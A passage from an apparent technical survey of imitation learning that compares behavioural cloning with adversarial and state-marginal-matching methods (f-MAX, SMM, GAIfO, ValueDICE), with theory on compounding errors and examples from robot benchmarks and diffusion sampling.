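Subsampling was probably the most serious handicap for cloning. Li and colleagues point out that MuJoCo's locomotion tasks have almost deterministic transitions and start from a narrow range of states. If a clone has learned a complete trajectory and starts from the same state, each action leads to the next state it has already seen, so errors don't build up. If 19 of every 20 state-action pairs are removed, the clone has to guess in most of the states along the way.

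They tested cloning with a single complete trajectory. An ordinary clone did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. Cloning with a small amount of weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, nearly matched the demonstrator. It also equalled ValueDICE, a method that matches state-action marginals and had previously beaten cloning in this setting.

Ghasemipour and colleagues selected checkpoints for their behavioural cloning policies, which had the effect of early stopping, so overfitting late in training can't explain why those policies failed. States missing from the demonstrations remain a plausible explanation.

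Li and colleagues also separated state matching from interaction with the environment, at least in theory, by considering a learner that has one demonstration and can't interact. For problems with finitely many states and runs of fixed length, they prove that minimising the sum of absolute differences between the marginals has exactly one solution, the clone, because the objective gives no guidance about states outside the data. The learner can still use a state-matching objective without interaction, but it gains nothing over cloning.

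Interaction isn't sufficient either. With 10 subsampled trajectories and access to the environment, ValueDICE failed, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which has the same matching goal, worked. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. ValueDICE lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value estimate that reinforcement learning algorithms use to keep training stable.

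### Half a million agents

For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings on ten tasks. For the locomotion robots, they used 11 demonstrations per task and also kept only every twentieth state-action pair. Several of their results are relevant to the two hypotheses.

A discriminator given only states did almost as well as one given states and actions. This supports the premise of the state-matching hypothesis that, in these tasks, states contain most of the information a learner needs.

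FAIRL's reward, however, did much worse than the other three they tried, mainly with off-policy reinforcement learning algorithms, which reuse data from older policies. Ghasemipour and colleagues had used one of these, SAC, and searched 16 combinations of settings for every task and dataset size. FAIRL, which is central to their argument, therefore seems to need unusually careful tuning.

Orsini and colleagues also measured how much of the apparent imitation comes from rewards that favour long runs. In tasks where a fall ends the run, the always-positive reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the others, but its advantage disappeared once they treated the end of a run as a state with its own reward. This bias towards long runs can't explain the whole gap between behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation, because the gap is also very large in HalfCheetah, where runs never end early.

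Small implementation choices had large effects. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Initialising the policy with behavioural cloning helped little, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly ruined the cloned policy.

Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand, had human demonstrations as well as machine-made ones. People pause to think and finish at different times, while the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. AIRL's reward did best on machine-made data, but −log(1 − D) did best on human data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the bounded Jensen-Shannon divergence works better when the learner can't remove the mismatch. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the results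 don't favour the mode-seeking hypothesis.

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* automatically tuned a range of methods in one setup, and its results favoured non-adversarial methods. Some of these methods also match states, so this is stronger evidence against training with a discriminator than against state matching.

### How errors compound

The usual theoretical argument against cloning depends on the length of a run, called the horizon H. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits. Over a run, the clone has about εH chances to go wrong, and each mistake can lose all the reward that follows, up to H. The total loss is therefore at most of order εH². Ross and Bagnell proved this in 2010, and a problem with three states can reach the bound.

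Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until its first mistake, after which it lies on the floor and earns nothing. If the clone makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, it loses about 5 points out of 100 over 100 steps, and about 368 out of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Making the horizon 10 times longer therefore makes the loss about 75 times larger. If the robot could get up at once, it would lose 0.1 points over 100 steps and 1 point over 1,000.

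Xu, Li and Yu's 2020 error bounds allow the corresponding comparison for discounted returns. If the total variation between the two policies' action choices averages ε over the demonstrator's states, the marginals can differ by up to ε/(1 − γ) and the returns by up to ε/(1 − γ)². If the total variation between the marginals is ε, the returns can differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the maximum difference in return is 10 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, out of a possible 100.

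The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two values of ε measure different things. Bringing marginals within 0.001 of each other is much harder than agreeing on 99.9% of actions. The comparison also assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's marginal, but it has only a few trajectories.

### Learning from one trajectory

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) address this second problem in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. The standard analysis bounds the error in estimating the demonstrator's marginal, then converts that bound into one on lost return. For n trajectories and |S| states, the loss is at most of order H√(|S|/n). If there are more states than trajectories, this bound does not rule out losing all the return. Yet adversarial methods often succeed with a single trajectory.

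They show this on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with an adversarial method that minimises total variation. The table gives the return lost relative to the demonstrator, averaged over five runs with one trajectory each:

| Horizon | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
| Total variation matching | 16 | −6 | 33 | −32 |

At 100 steps there is nothing to choose between them. At 2,000 steps the clone has lost thousands of points and the adversarial learner none. (Li and colleagues, who are the same four researchers in a different order, had shown that a clone with weight decay can nearly match the demonstrator from one complete trajectory on this kind of task. Cloning doesn't have to fail this badly.)

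Their explanation is that the learner can infer from later states which earlier actions were right. Consider a task with two steps, two good states and one bad state that the agent can never leave. A run starts in either good state with equal probability. The right action keeps the agent in the good states, and the wrong one sends it to the bad state. The two demonstrations both happen to start in the first good state. One stays there and the other moves to the second.

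No demonstration starts in the second good state, so a clone that starts there picks an action at random. It goes wrong in a quarter of its runs and loses half a point out of 2. For a learner that matches marginals, the missing data also make the mismatch at the first step the same whichever action it takes. But the wrong action puts it in the bad state at the second step, and the demonstrator is never there. The learner must therefore take the right action to get the best match, even though no demonstration showed that action from that start.

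Xu and colleagues prove that this works in general for tasks where every wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out. The loss is then at most of order 1, whatever the horizon, and falls as √(|S|/n) with more data. The proof assumes a finite set of states, a deterministic demonstrator, an exact minimiser, and a learner that knows where each action leads. It also assumes that the right action can lead from any good state to any other.

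They also describe tasks where the effect vanishes. If no action ever moves the agent to another state, a mistake doesn't affect later states, and the task becomes H unrelated problems. Matching then loses up to order H√(|S|/n), and this bound is tight.

### Does cloning really pay for long horizons?

In a test with 19 good states, one bad state and 1,000 steps, Xu and colleagues found that after learning from one demonstration, the matching learner lost 0.71 out of 1,000 points, while the clone lost 998.87. Their clone learns a separate policy for each time step, so it sees only one good state per step in a single demonstration and guesses in the other 18. If the good states are equally likely, it errs with probability 18/19 × ½, about 0.47, at every step and earns about 1.1 points before it fails, which agrees with the measured loss.

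A clone that used one policy for all steps would have dozens of examples of each of the 19 states from the same run. The demonstrator always takes the same action in the good states, so this clone would copy it perfectly. Much of the horizon penalty in this example comes from having to learn a thousand policies instead of one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turn this observation into a general theorem. They study cloning with the usual log loss, −log π(a|s). For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ,

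J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where J is now the undiscounted return, Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| is their number, and R is the largest total reward in a run. The horizon enters only through R and |Π|. If each step pays up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. As a share of the possible reward, it doesn't grow at all.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. An error rate of 0.1% can mean that every run contains a slip about once per thousand steps, which ruins most long runs, or that one run in a thousand is wrong throughout, in which case very few runs are ruined. A policy with scattered slips would almost certainly have disagreed with some of the demonstrations, so training would have ruled it out. For instance, a policy that departs from the demonstrator in one run out of five has less than a 0.1% chance (0.8³²) of agreeing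 with 32 complete demonstrations.

The learner also doesn't need extra data about its own states. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability of ever disagreeing is the same whether measured along the learner's runs or the demonstrator's. The formal proof uses squared Hellinger distance, the f-divergence with f(u) = (√u − 1)², to measure the distance between trajectory distributions.

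If the policy can differ at every step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic penalty returns. But nearly all practical learners use one network for the whole run. For these, Foster and colleagues prove that no method improves on a loss of order H/n for every policy class, even if it can query the demonstrator and knows the dynamics. Interaction can still help on particular tasks.

Their experiments fit the theorem. On Walker2d, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, using complete trajectories and a demonstrator that always took its average action. The clone's loss stayed about the same as a share of the demonstrator's return. In a task where a language model had to close brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length, but longer strings also required a more complex policy.

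Three conditions of the theorem matter for the original benchmark. First, it requires complete trajectories, but Ghasemipour and colleagues discarded 95% of each one, so an error confined to the discarded steps would go unnoticed in training. Second, their demonstrators sampled actions from a distribution, and in that case the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√n. With R = H, a learner may then need on the order of H² trajectories. Third, the policy class must contain the demonstrator's policy. The benchmark met this condition because learner and demonstrator had the same architecture.

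### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements makes sense when a learner chooses between left and right, but a learner that chooses a steering angle will almost never output exactly the demonstrator's number. It disagrees slightly at every step, and its performance depends on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies these differences.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the amplification can be exponential in the horizon. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it. A smooth, deterministic learner can still make errors in operation that are exponentially larger than its errors on the demonstrator's data, and adding noise of a fixed size doesn't help.

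The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The data don't show which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that fits the demonstrations well destabilises one of the systems.

Changing the loss function can't help, because the learner doesn't know the dynamics. The result covers every algorithm that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without interaction. It doesn't apply to a learner that can try its policy out and see which states it reaches. This is the strongest theoretical argument for interaction on robots, and it has little to do with which divergence the learner minimises.

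For some systems, a learner can avoid exponential errors without interaction. If the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, ordinary cloning works. More complex policies can also help, including diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise, and policies that commit to several actions at a time. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a diffusion policy drifted less than a standard clone, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Sending no control signal beat every learned policy in the end, because the system was stable until a learner tried to steer it. For unstable systems, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential errors without interaction.

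Such cases may be rare in practice. Walker2d has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon there.

### What if the learner can't represent the demonstrator?

A policy class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy. Some error then remains however much data the learner has, and cloning's performance can degrade as the horizon H grows. If the best policy in the class has an average per-step error of ε, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for simple error-counting allows a loss of order RHε. Their bound for log loss avoids the factor H, but only if the class contains a policy close to the demonstrator's under a stricter measure that compares whole trajectories.

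Inverse reinforcement learning imposes a different kind of restriction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the version with an entropy bonus, which looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are least suboptimal. They prove that with unlimited data it is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the policies that are optimal for some reward in the chosen class. With finite data, the equivalence is still exact if the start state and transitions are deterministic.

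Any advantage over cloning in a deterministic environment must therefore come from the limits on the reward class. A simple class helps when it is combined with knowledge of the environment. For example, with a reward for moving forwards, a robot can choose what to do in states that no demonstration covers, provided it can work out where its actions lead.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when rewards are weighted sums of given features, the learner's trajectory KL approaches the best value in the class at a rate of 1/n, even under misspecification, but that best value may still be poor.

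Like behavioural cloning, trajectory KL doesn't account for whether a mistake can be undone, whereas a divergence between marginals does. The case for an explicit state-matching term is therefore clearest under misspecification, when the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy, because the term's advantage then doesn't disappear with more data. But misspecification can't explain the f-MAX benchmark results, since the learners there could represent their demonstrators.

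### When is it worth matching states online?

State matching and interaction overlap as explanations. A learner in an unknown environment must run its policy to measure its own state marginal, and Li and colleagues' theorem suggests that the matching objective has no effect until the learner can make that measurement. The combination of the two best explains the benchmark's result, which was obtained on data that put cloning at a disadvantage.

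The combination should help most when demonstrations don't cover every situation and mistakes have visible, lasting consequences, as when a robot falls. The learner can then use later states to identify which earlier actions were wrong. It should also help when small control errors grow quickly, or when the policy class forces some error and the learner has to avoid errors it can't undo. These benefits depend on the learner being able to practise, often for millions of steps, in an environment where failure does little harm.

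Cloning is the better first choice with complete trajectories in a nearly deterministic environment, or with many demonstrations and a single shared policy that can represent the demonstrator. With enough data, it may also have the better guarantee. In the worst cases with a finite number of states |S|, H steps and n demonstrations, cloning's loss is of order |S|H²/n and total variation matching's is of order H√(|S|/n), so cloning's is smaller once n exceeds |S|H². For 20 states and 1,000 steps, that takes 20 million demonstrations if the clone learns a separate policy for every step, but a clone with one policy for the whole run may need only a few.

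## What can a target distribution over states teach on its own?

The f-MAX loop uses the demonstrator only as a source of samples, which need not come from an agent. Instead of using demonstrations, we could specify how much time the learner should spend in each state and train it to match that distribution. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a way to teach agents to explore.

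State marginal matching (SMM) takes a target distribution p*(s) and looks for the policy that minimises

KL(ρ_π(s) || p*(s))

This is the reverse KL, with the target in the demonstrator's place. Minimising it is the same as maximising

E_{ρ_π}[log p*(s)] + H(ρ_π(s))

where H is the entropy of the state marginal. The first term favours states that are likely under the target. On its own, it would send the learner to the single most likely state it could reach and keep it there. The entropy term makes it spread its time. If the target is uniform, only the entropy matters, and the learner tries to visit every state equally often. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, had studied this special case a year earlier.

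Entropy over states differs from the bonus for random actions that algorithms like SAC use. An agent that steps at random in a long corridor gets a high bonus but stays near where it started. When Lee and colleagues placed a simulated agent at the meeting point of several long hallways, SAC rarely explored more than 20% of them to the end, while SMM consistently explored 60%.

### A reward that moves with the policy

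The SMM objective has the form of an expected reward, where the reward is log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s). Like AIRL's reward log u, this difference is positive at states the learner visits too rarely and negative at states it visits too often. But the reward depends on ρ_π, which changes with the policy, so this isn't an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, and a deterministic policy usually can't cover a spread-out target.

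Lee and colleagues replace ρ_π with a separate density model q and solve

max_π min_q E_{ρ_π}[log p*(s) − log q(s)]

The average equals −KL(ρ_π || p*) + KL(ρ_π || q), so the best q is ρ_π, which leaves the original objective. This makes the problem a zero-sum game between the policy and the density model.

Alternating between updating the policy and refitting the density model can go on forever. Suppose the agent chooses a left or right room at the start of each run and stays there, and the target gives each room probability 0.5. If the agent goes left 60% of the time, the rewards are log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 on the left and log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the right, so the best response is always to go right. After we refit the density model, the left room has an enormous reward, and the best response is always to go left. The policy keeps switching between always left and always right, which are both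 much further from the target than the policy it started with. Lee and colleagues saw the same thing in a small gridworld, where the policy and the density model kept alternating between the left and right halves.

Their remedy is fictitious play, an old method for solving games. In it, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. The density model is fitted to the states visited by all earlier policies, so once one policy has gone left and another right, neither room appears under-visited. The algorithm returns all the policies instead of only the last one. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random and follows it to the end. Together the policies match the target, even though each may visit only one room.

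Lee and colleagues write that fictitious play converges in finite time, but the classical theorem they cite guarantees convergence only in the limit, and only for games with finitely many strategies. It therefore has little bearing on neural networks. A better argument supports the version they ran, which keeps only the latest density model. Let ρ̄ be the average marginal of all the policies so far. KL(ρ̄ || p*) is convex in ρ̄, and its slope at state s is log ρ̄(s) − log p*(s) + 1. A policy trained on the reward log p* − log ρ̄ therefore moves down this slope as far as the environment allows, and adding that policy to the collection moves ρ̄ a small step towards the policy's marginal.

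This is the Frank-Wolfe method from convex optimisation, on which Hazan and colleagues also base their algorithm. They prove that the algorithm is efficient if a planner can approximately solve the reinforcement learning problem at each step. For finite state spaces, they also bound the number of samples it needs, but the bound may not be very practical. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates that using this method to cover the states well enough to plan for any later reward would take a number of samples that grows with the fifth power of the number of states.

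### How well does it explore?

Lee and colleagues' main simulated test used a Fetch robot arm with a block on a table. The target was uniform over block positions, with little mass on states where the block had fallen off or the gripper was far away. After a million steps of training, SMM's state entropy was at least as high as that of any other method. They concede that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because SMM maximises the quantity they measured.

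In a more independent test, the agent searched for a hidden goal position for the block. SMM's success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best method, a curiosity method that rewards the agent for reaching states where a predictive model makes errors. SMM also reached that method's level in a quarter as many episodes. Without historical averaging, SMM did only about as well as the curiosity method. Lee and colleagues argue that curiosity methods set up almost the same game but return only the last policy. Averaging over past policies improved those methods too.

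On a real three-fingered robot hand, SMM policies trained in simulation turned a valve more, and further in both directions, than SAC policies did. Each method had only five training runs, and the difference in total rotation is barely significant (p = 0.046).

Uneven coverage can be a better target for a search than uniform coverage. Suppose the goal is in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, and we want to find it in as few episodes as possible. Lee and colleagues bound the expected number of episodes by taking the probability that the goal is in each place, dividing it by the share of time spent there, and summing over all places. The bound is smallest when the shares of time are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which here means 75% in A and 25% in B. It is then 1.6 episodes, compared with 2 for either an even split or a 90/10 split.

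### Drawing the target by hand

SMM needs a formula for the target density, but only up to a constant factor. We can get one from any reward function by setting p* proportional to exp(reward). SMM also needs a model of the learner's density, which is hard to fit in high dimensions.

Ghasemipour and colleagues avoid both requirements by leaving the actions out of f-MAX. Their discriminator compares the learner's states with samples from the target, and the samples can come from a short script. (Ni and colleagues' f-IRL can start from a density too, but learns a reward that stays fixed, and score-based methods learn the slope of the log density.) They tried the reverse KL version on four tasks:

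- **Point mass:** An agent that moves freely in a plane learned to trace a figure of eight and a spiral.
- **Drawing:** A simulated arm with seven joints learned to trace a sine wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder.
- **Pushing:** The same arm had to push an object to a goal. The target was a set of lines from the arm's starting position to possible object positions, plus a cloud of points at the goal.
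- **Exploring:** A Fetch arm learned to push a block all over a marked region of the table without letting it leave the region.

They present the results as pictures and videos, without a numerical measure of fit. They say the pushing result is "far from what can be achieved" by reinforcement learning with the task's own reward, but find it intriguing that lines and points in space could guide a policy at all.

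### Targets that no policy can reach

A learner with the same body and environment as the demonstrator can always match the demonstrator's state marginal, but it may not be able to match a hand-drawn target. Lee and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues both count it as an advantage that the target need not be achievable, because nobody has to work out in advance what is physically possible. If an exact match is impossible, however, the choice of divergence matters again.

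Suppose a learner starts at the left end of a corridor of five cells and can stay or move one cell at each step, with γ = 0.9. The target puts half of its mass on each end and one part in a million on each cell between. To reach the right end, the learner must spend time in cells with almost no target mass. The best policy under reverse KL crosses the corridor in about 7% of runs and spends 5% of its time at the right end. The best policy under forward KL crosses in 56% of runs and spends 36% of its time there. If the middle cells had no target mass, reverse KL would be infinite for any policy that crosses, so the learner would stay at the left end forever.

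Targets like this are also difficult to match in practice. The discriminator may assign a high reward to the far end, but a learner that has never been there doesn't receive that reward, and it receives less reward for its first steps in that direction than for staying put. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that disconnected modes may be very hard for a policy to discover.

Their own pushing target had such a gap. The script placed the object either at least 0.17 units from the goal or scattered around the goal with a standard deviation of 0.02. Every successful push has to cross the region between, where the target has almost no points. This may be one reason the result was poor.

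Lee and colleagues found that even a mild target can be hard to match. When they changed the Fetch target to favour the left half of the table, SMM got twice as close to it as SAC did, but no method matched it exactly.

### Which features of the state?

People rarely want to specify a distribution over every joint angle and velocity of a robot, so both groups define targets on a few features, such as the position of a block. *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit built around this idea, in which the user picks the features and sketches a distribution over them. In one demonstration, a simulated four-legged robot learned to hop when given a target with two peaks in horizontal velocity.

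Nothing in the target specified hopping. Leaving out features cannot increase an f-divergence, so a good match on velocity doesn't guarantee anything about posture, energy use or damage to the robot.

Gu and colleagues measured the fit by energy distance, which is twice the average distance between a learner point and a target point, minus the average distance between two learner points and between two target points. It is zero only if the distributions agree. These are the averages over 10 seeds for three rewards, where lower is better:

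| Robot | AIRL reward | log D reward | log p* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.45 | 0.52 | 2.61 |
| Ant | 2.59 | 0.80 | 1.83 |
| Humanoid | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.04 |

The reward log p* has no entropy term, so in theory it should drive the learner to a peak of the target. It did worst on two robots but beat AIRL's reward on Ant. Results varied widely between seeds, and the ranking of the other two rewards changed from robot to robot. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that energy distance is meaningful only for a few features in which straight-line distance measures similarity.

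### Walking round a ring

Even a perfect match on the full state may not determine the behaviour. On a ring of cells where each run starts in a random cell, a demonstrator that always walks clockwise visits every cell equally often. So do a learner that always walks anticlockwise and one that never moves. All three have the same state marginal, so every f-divergence between their marginals is zero. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this limitation with clockwise and anticlockwise movement in *Learning from Observation*, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say for the same reason that state marginal matching isn't really imitation learning.

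The ambiguity doesn't matter if the reward depends only on the cell, because all three policies then have the same return. But if the reward is given only for clockwise laps, two of the three receive nothing.

What a target distribution over states can teach also depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes velocity, the three policies no longer have matching state distributions. Observations from the standard simulated robots include velocities, which probably helps explain why Orsini and colleagues' discriminator needed actions so little.

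### Matching transitions

Another solution is to compare pairs of consecutive states. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) introduced GAIfO, which is GAIL with a classifier that takes (s,s') as input instead of (s,a). On the ring, clockwise and anticlockwise walkers have no transitions in common, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their transition distributions is log 2, the maximum.

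GAIfO is mainly meant for learning from demonstrations that don't include actions, such as videos. Researchers call this imitation from observation, or learning from observation. The main alternative at the time, behavioural cloning from observation, trains an inverse dynamics model to predict the action that leads from one state to the next. It then uses the model to fill in the missing actions and applies behavioural cloning to the completed demonstrations.

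Torabi and colleagues compared GAIfO with cloning from inferred actions on four simulated tasks. Cloning did very well at keeping a double pendulum upright but badly at swinging up a pendulum, hopping and walking, where early mistakes lead the learner away from the demonstrations. GAIfO did well on all four and came close to GAIL, even though GAIL had the demonstrator's actions. When the demonstrations were images, GAIfO fell short of the demonstrator but matched an agent that had learned from images with the true reward. This suggests that the use of images, rather than the missing actions, limited its performance.

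The information lost without actions has an exact expression when the learner and demonstrator share an environment. The next state follows the same probabilities P(s'|s,a) for both, so adding s' to the state-action pair doesn't change the KL divergence. Splitting the KL over (s,a,s') the other way gives

KL(ρ_π(s,a) || ρ_E(s,a)) = KL(ρ_π(s,s') || ρ_E(s,s')) + E_{ρ_π(s,s')}[KL(ρ_π(a|s,s') || ρ_E(a|s,s'))]

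The last term is the inverse dynamics disagreement. Burnwal and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with identifying it as the gap between GAIL and GAIfO. It is zero if only one action can produce each transition. Otherwise, the learner may reach the same states through different actions, for example by tensing opposing muscles and wasting energy. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment, not necessarily to take the same actions.

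Matching the distribution of transitions doesn't guarantee that longer patterns match. Neither does matching state-action marginals, as the example of the coin-tossing demonstrator in the two-state world showed. Suppose the demonstrator on the ring tosses a coin before each run to choose clockwise or anticlockwise, then walks that way for the whole run. A learner that tosses a coin at every step has the same distribution of transitions. But after 100 steps on a large ring, the learner is typically about 10 cells from its start, while the demonstrator has walked 100 cells in one direction.

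### Learning from a different body

State-only demonstrations can come from an agent with different dynamics, such as a faster robot or a person, but the learner may then be unable to reproduce the demonstrated transitions.

Suppose the demonstrator on the ring jumps two cells clockwise at each step, and the learner can move only one. No learner policy shares a transition with the demonstrator, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their transition distributions is log 2 for every policy. Matching state distributions instead doesn't help, because walking in either direction gives a perfect match. In practice, a smooth classifier would probably treat one clockwise step as similar to two, but the divergence itself doesn't measure how similar transitions are.

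Optimal transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, take into account how far apart states are. If we define the distance between two transitions as the distance between their starting cells plus the distance between their final cells, the demonstrator's transitions are at distance 1 from clockwise steps, 2 from standing still and 3 from anticlockwise steps. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of discrepancy between distributions as the main design decision in imitation by distribution matching.

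Some methods instead estimate which demonstrated transitions the learner can perform and give the others less weight. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) makes this estimate from the robot's own experience. Reweighting helps when some of the demonstration is feasible, but on this ring none of it is. Burnwal and colleagues also describe methods that treat the demonstrated states as a sequence of goals and let a separate controller work out how to reach each one. The slower learner could then follow the demonstrator round the ring, taking two steps for every jump.

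Both distribution matching and action inference are still in use. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) sorts current work into methods that recover a reward or matching objective from observations and methods that infer actions and then clone them. Burnwal and colleagues list recent variants of GAIfO that use a diffusion model as the discriminator or compare video images patch by patch. Other methods work offline, combining state-only demonstrations with recordings of the learner's own actions. These recordings may be of any quality.

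### Training a diffusion sampler

*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) applies state matching to image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using a trained network called a denoiser. The sampling procedure has its own settings, such as how strongly to push towards a requested class and how much fresh noise to inject, which engineers usually tune by trial and error.

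Bourdrez and colleagues train a policy to choose the settings at each step while the denoiser stays fixed. The state is the partly denoised image together with its noise level. Nobody has demonstrations of good settings, but samples of good states are easy to produce by adding the right amount of noise to real images. The designer still has to choose the share of time spent at each noise level, which is part of the target distribution.

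They prove a policy gradient formula that minimises the learning signal f(u) − u f'(u). This signal is the reward from the envelope argument with its sign reversed. For forward KL, it amounts to a reward of u, which Ghasemipour and colleagues had rejected. Here the policy trained successfully with that reward, using a standard limit on the size of each update.

These are the results for class guidance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they cover.

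| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant setting | 2.07 | 80.6 | 70.9 |
| Policy, forward KL | 2.02 | 79.8 | 71.9 |
| Policy, reverse KL | 2.38 | 81.2 | 70.6 |

Forward KL gave more variety and reverse KL more realism, as expected given that forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking. Across the ten combinations of dataset and setting, forward KL had higher recall in nine, and reverse KL had equal or higher precision in all ten. The differences are small, at most about one and a half points, but they are more consistent than any in the robot benchmarks.

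The gains in overall quality are more mixed. A learned policy for injecting noise roughly matched the hand-tuned settings. A policy that could send an image back to a higher noise level reached a slightly better FID than its baseline on 64-pixel ImageNet, with 52 denoiser evaluations instead of 350. But on a dataset of faces, its FID was worse than the baseline's, at 3.04 against 2.60.

On ImageNet, training a policy took about 161 exaflops (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each), one-eighteenth of the compute for a fine grid search over three settings. A coarse search over two settings would have taken 140 exaflops. The policy also adds 16% to the compute needed to generate each image.

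Diffusion sampling suits state matching unusually well because the quality of an image depends on the final state, not the settings that led to it. It therefore doesn't matter that different sequences of actions can produce the same states.

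## Can the distributions be matched without a discriminator game?

Adversarial imitation needs new runs of the learner whenever the policy changes, because the discriminator estimates a density ratio that depends on the current policy. It also needs a separate reinforcement learning algorithm to update the policy using that estimate. Several later methods still match marginals but drop one or both requirements. Methods without a discriminator may still involve a game in which the policy is trained against another network.

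### ValueDICE

Discriminator-Actor-Critic saves on runs by training its discriminator on a replay buffer, a store of what earlier versions of the policy did. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, object that the algorithm then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of old policies instead of the current one. Their alternative, ValueDICE, rewrites the divergence so that it no longer contains an average over the learner's behaviour. It starts from a variational form of reverse KL due to Donsker and Varadhan:

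−KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) = min_x {log E_{ρ_E}[exp x(s,a)] − E_{ρ_π}[x(s,a)]}

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant. Demonstrations are enough to estimate the first average, but the second needs runs of the current policy. To remove it, Kostrikov and colleagues write x as the difference between a new function ν and its discounted average one step later:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')]

Here a' is the action that the current policy picks in the next state s'. Along a run of the learner, the −γν term at each step cancels the ν term at the next, and only the first step survives:

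E_{ρ_π}[x(s,a)] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

For the two-state learner that leaves A half of the time, the right-hand side is 0.05 ν(stay) + 0.05 ν(move), whatever ν is in B. Working out the left-hand side from the learner's marginal gives the same answer. The full objective is

max_π min_ν {log E_{ρ_E}[exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]}

We can estimate all of this from demonstrations, recorded starting states and the policy's action probabilities. At its optimum, ν is a Q-function that gives the expected discounted total of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) from taking action a in state s and then following π. This log ratio is the negative of AIRL's reward, so a policy that picks actions with low ν is doing reinforcement learning on AIRL's reward, without an explicit reward or a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. But training is still a game, because the policy and ν are optimised in opposite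 directions on the same objective.

The substitution requires a bounded log ratio. In the two-state world, the demonstrator never stays in A, so ν(stay) appears only in the last term, and the minimisation drives it to infinity. This is correct because the reverse KL is infinite for this learner, but a network can't converge to an infinite value.

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, find three faults in the method:

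- **Biased gradients.** The logarithm of a small batch's average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Kostrikov and colleagues knew this and found the biased gradients good enough in practice.
- **A changed objective.** When demonstrations are few, ValueDICE mixes 10% of replay data into both marginals. An exact match is still optimal, but the mixture may rank imperfect matches differently.
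- **A hidden assumption.** The cancellation requires samples from a stationary state-action distribution, and real training data rarely meet this condition. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on four types of HalfCheetah demonstrations and found that its success depended on which type it received.

With one demonstration trajectory per task, ValueDICE did at least as well as Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every MuJoCo task except Walker2d. With ten trajectories, behavioural cloning also recovered the demonstrator's performance, and Li and colleagues later showed that behavioural cloning with weight decay needs only one.

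### IQ-Learn

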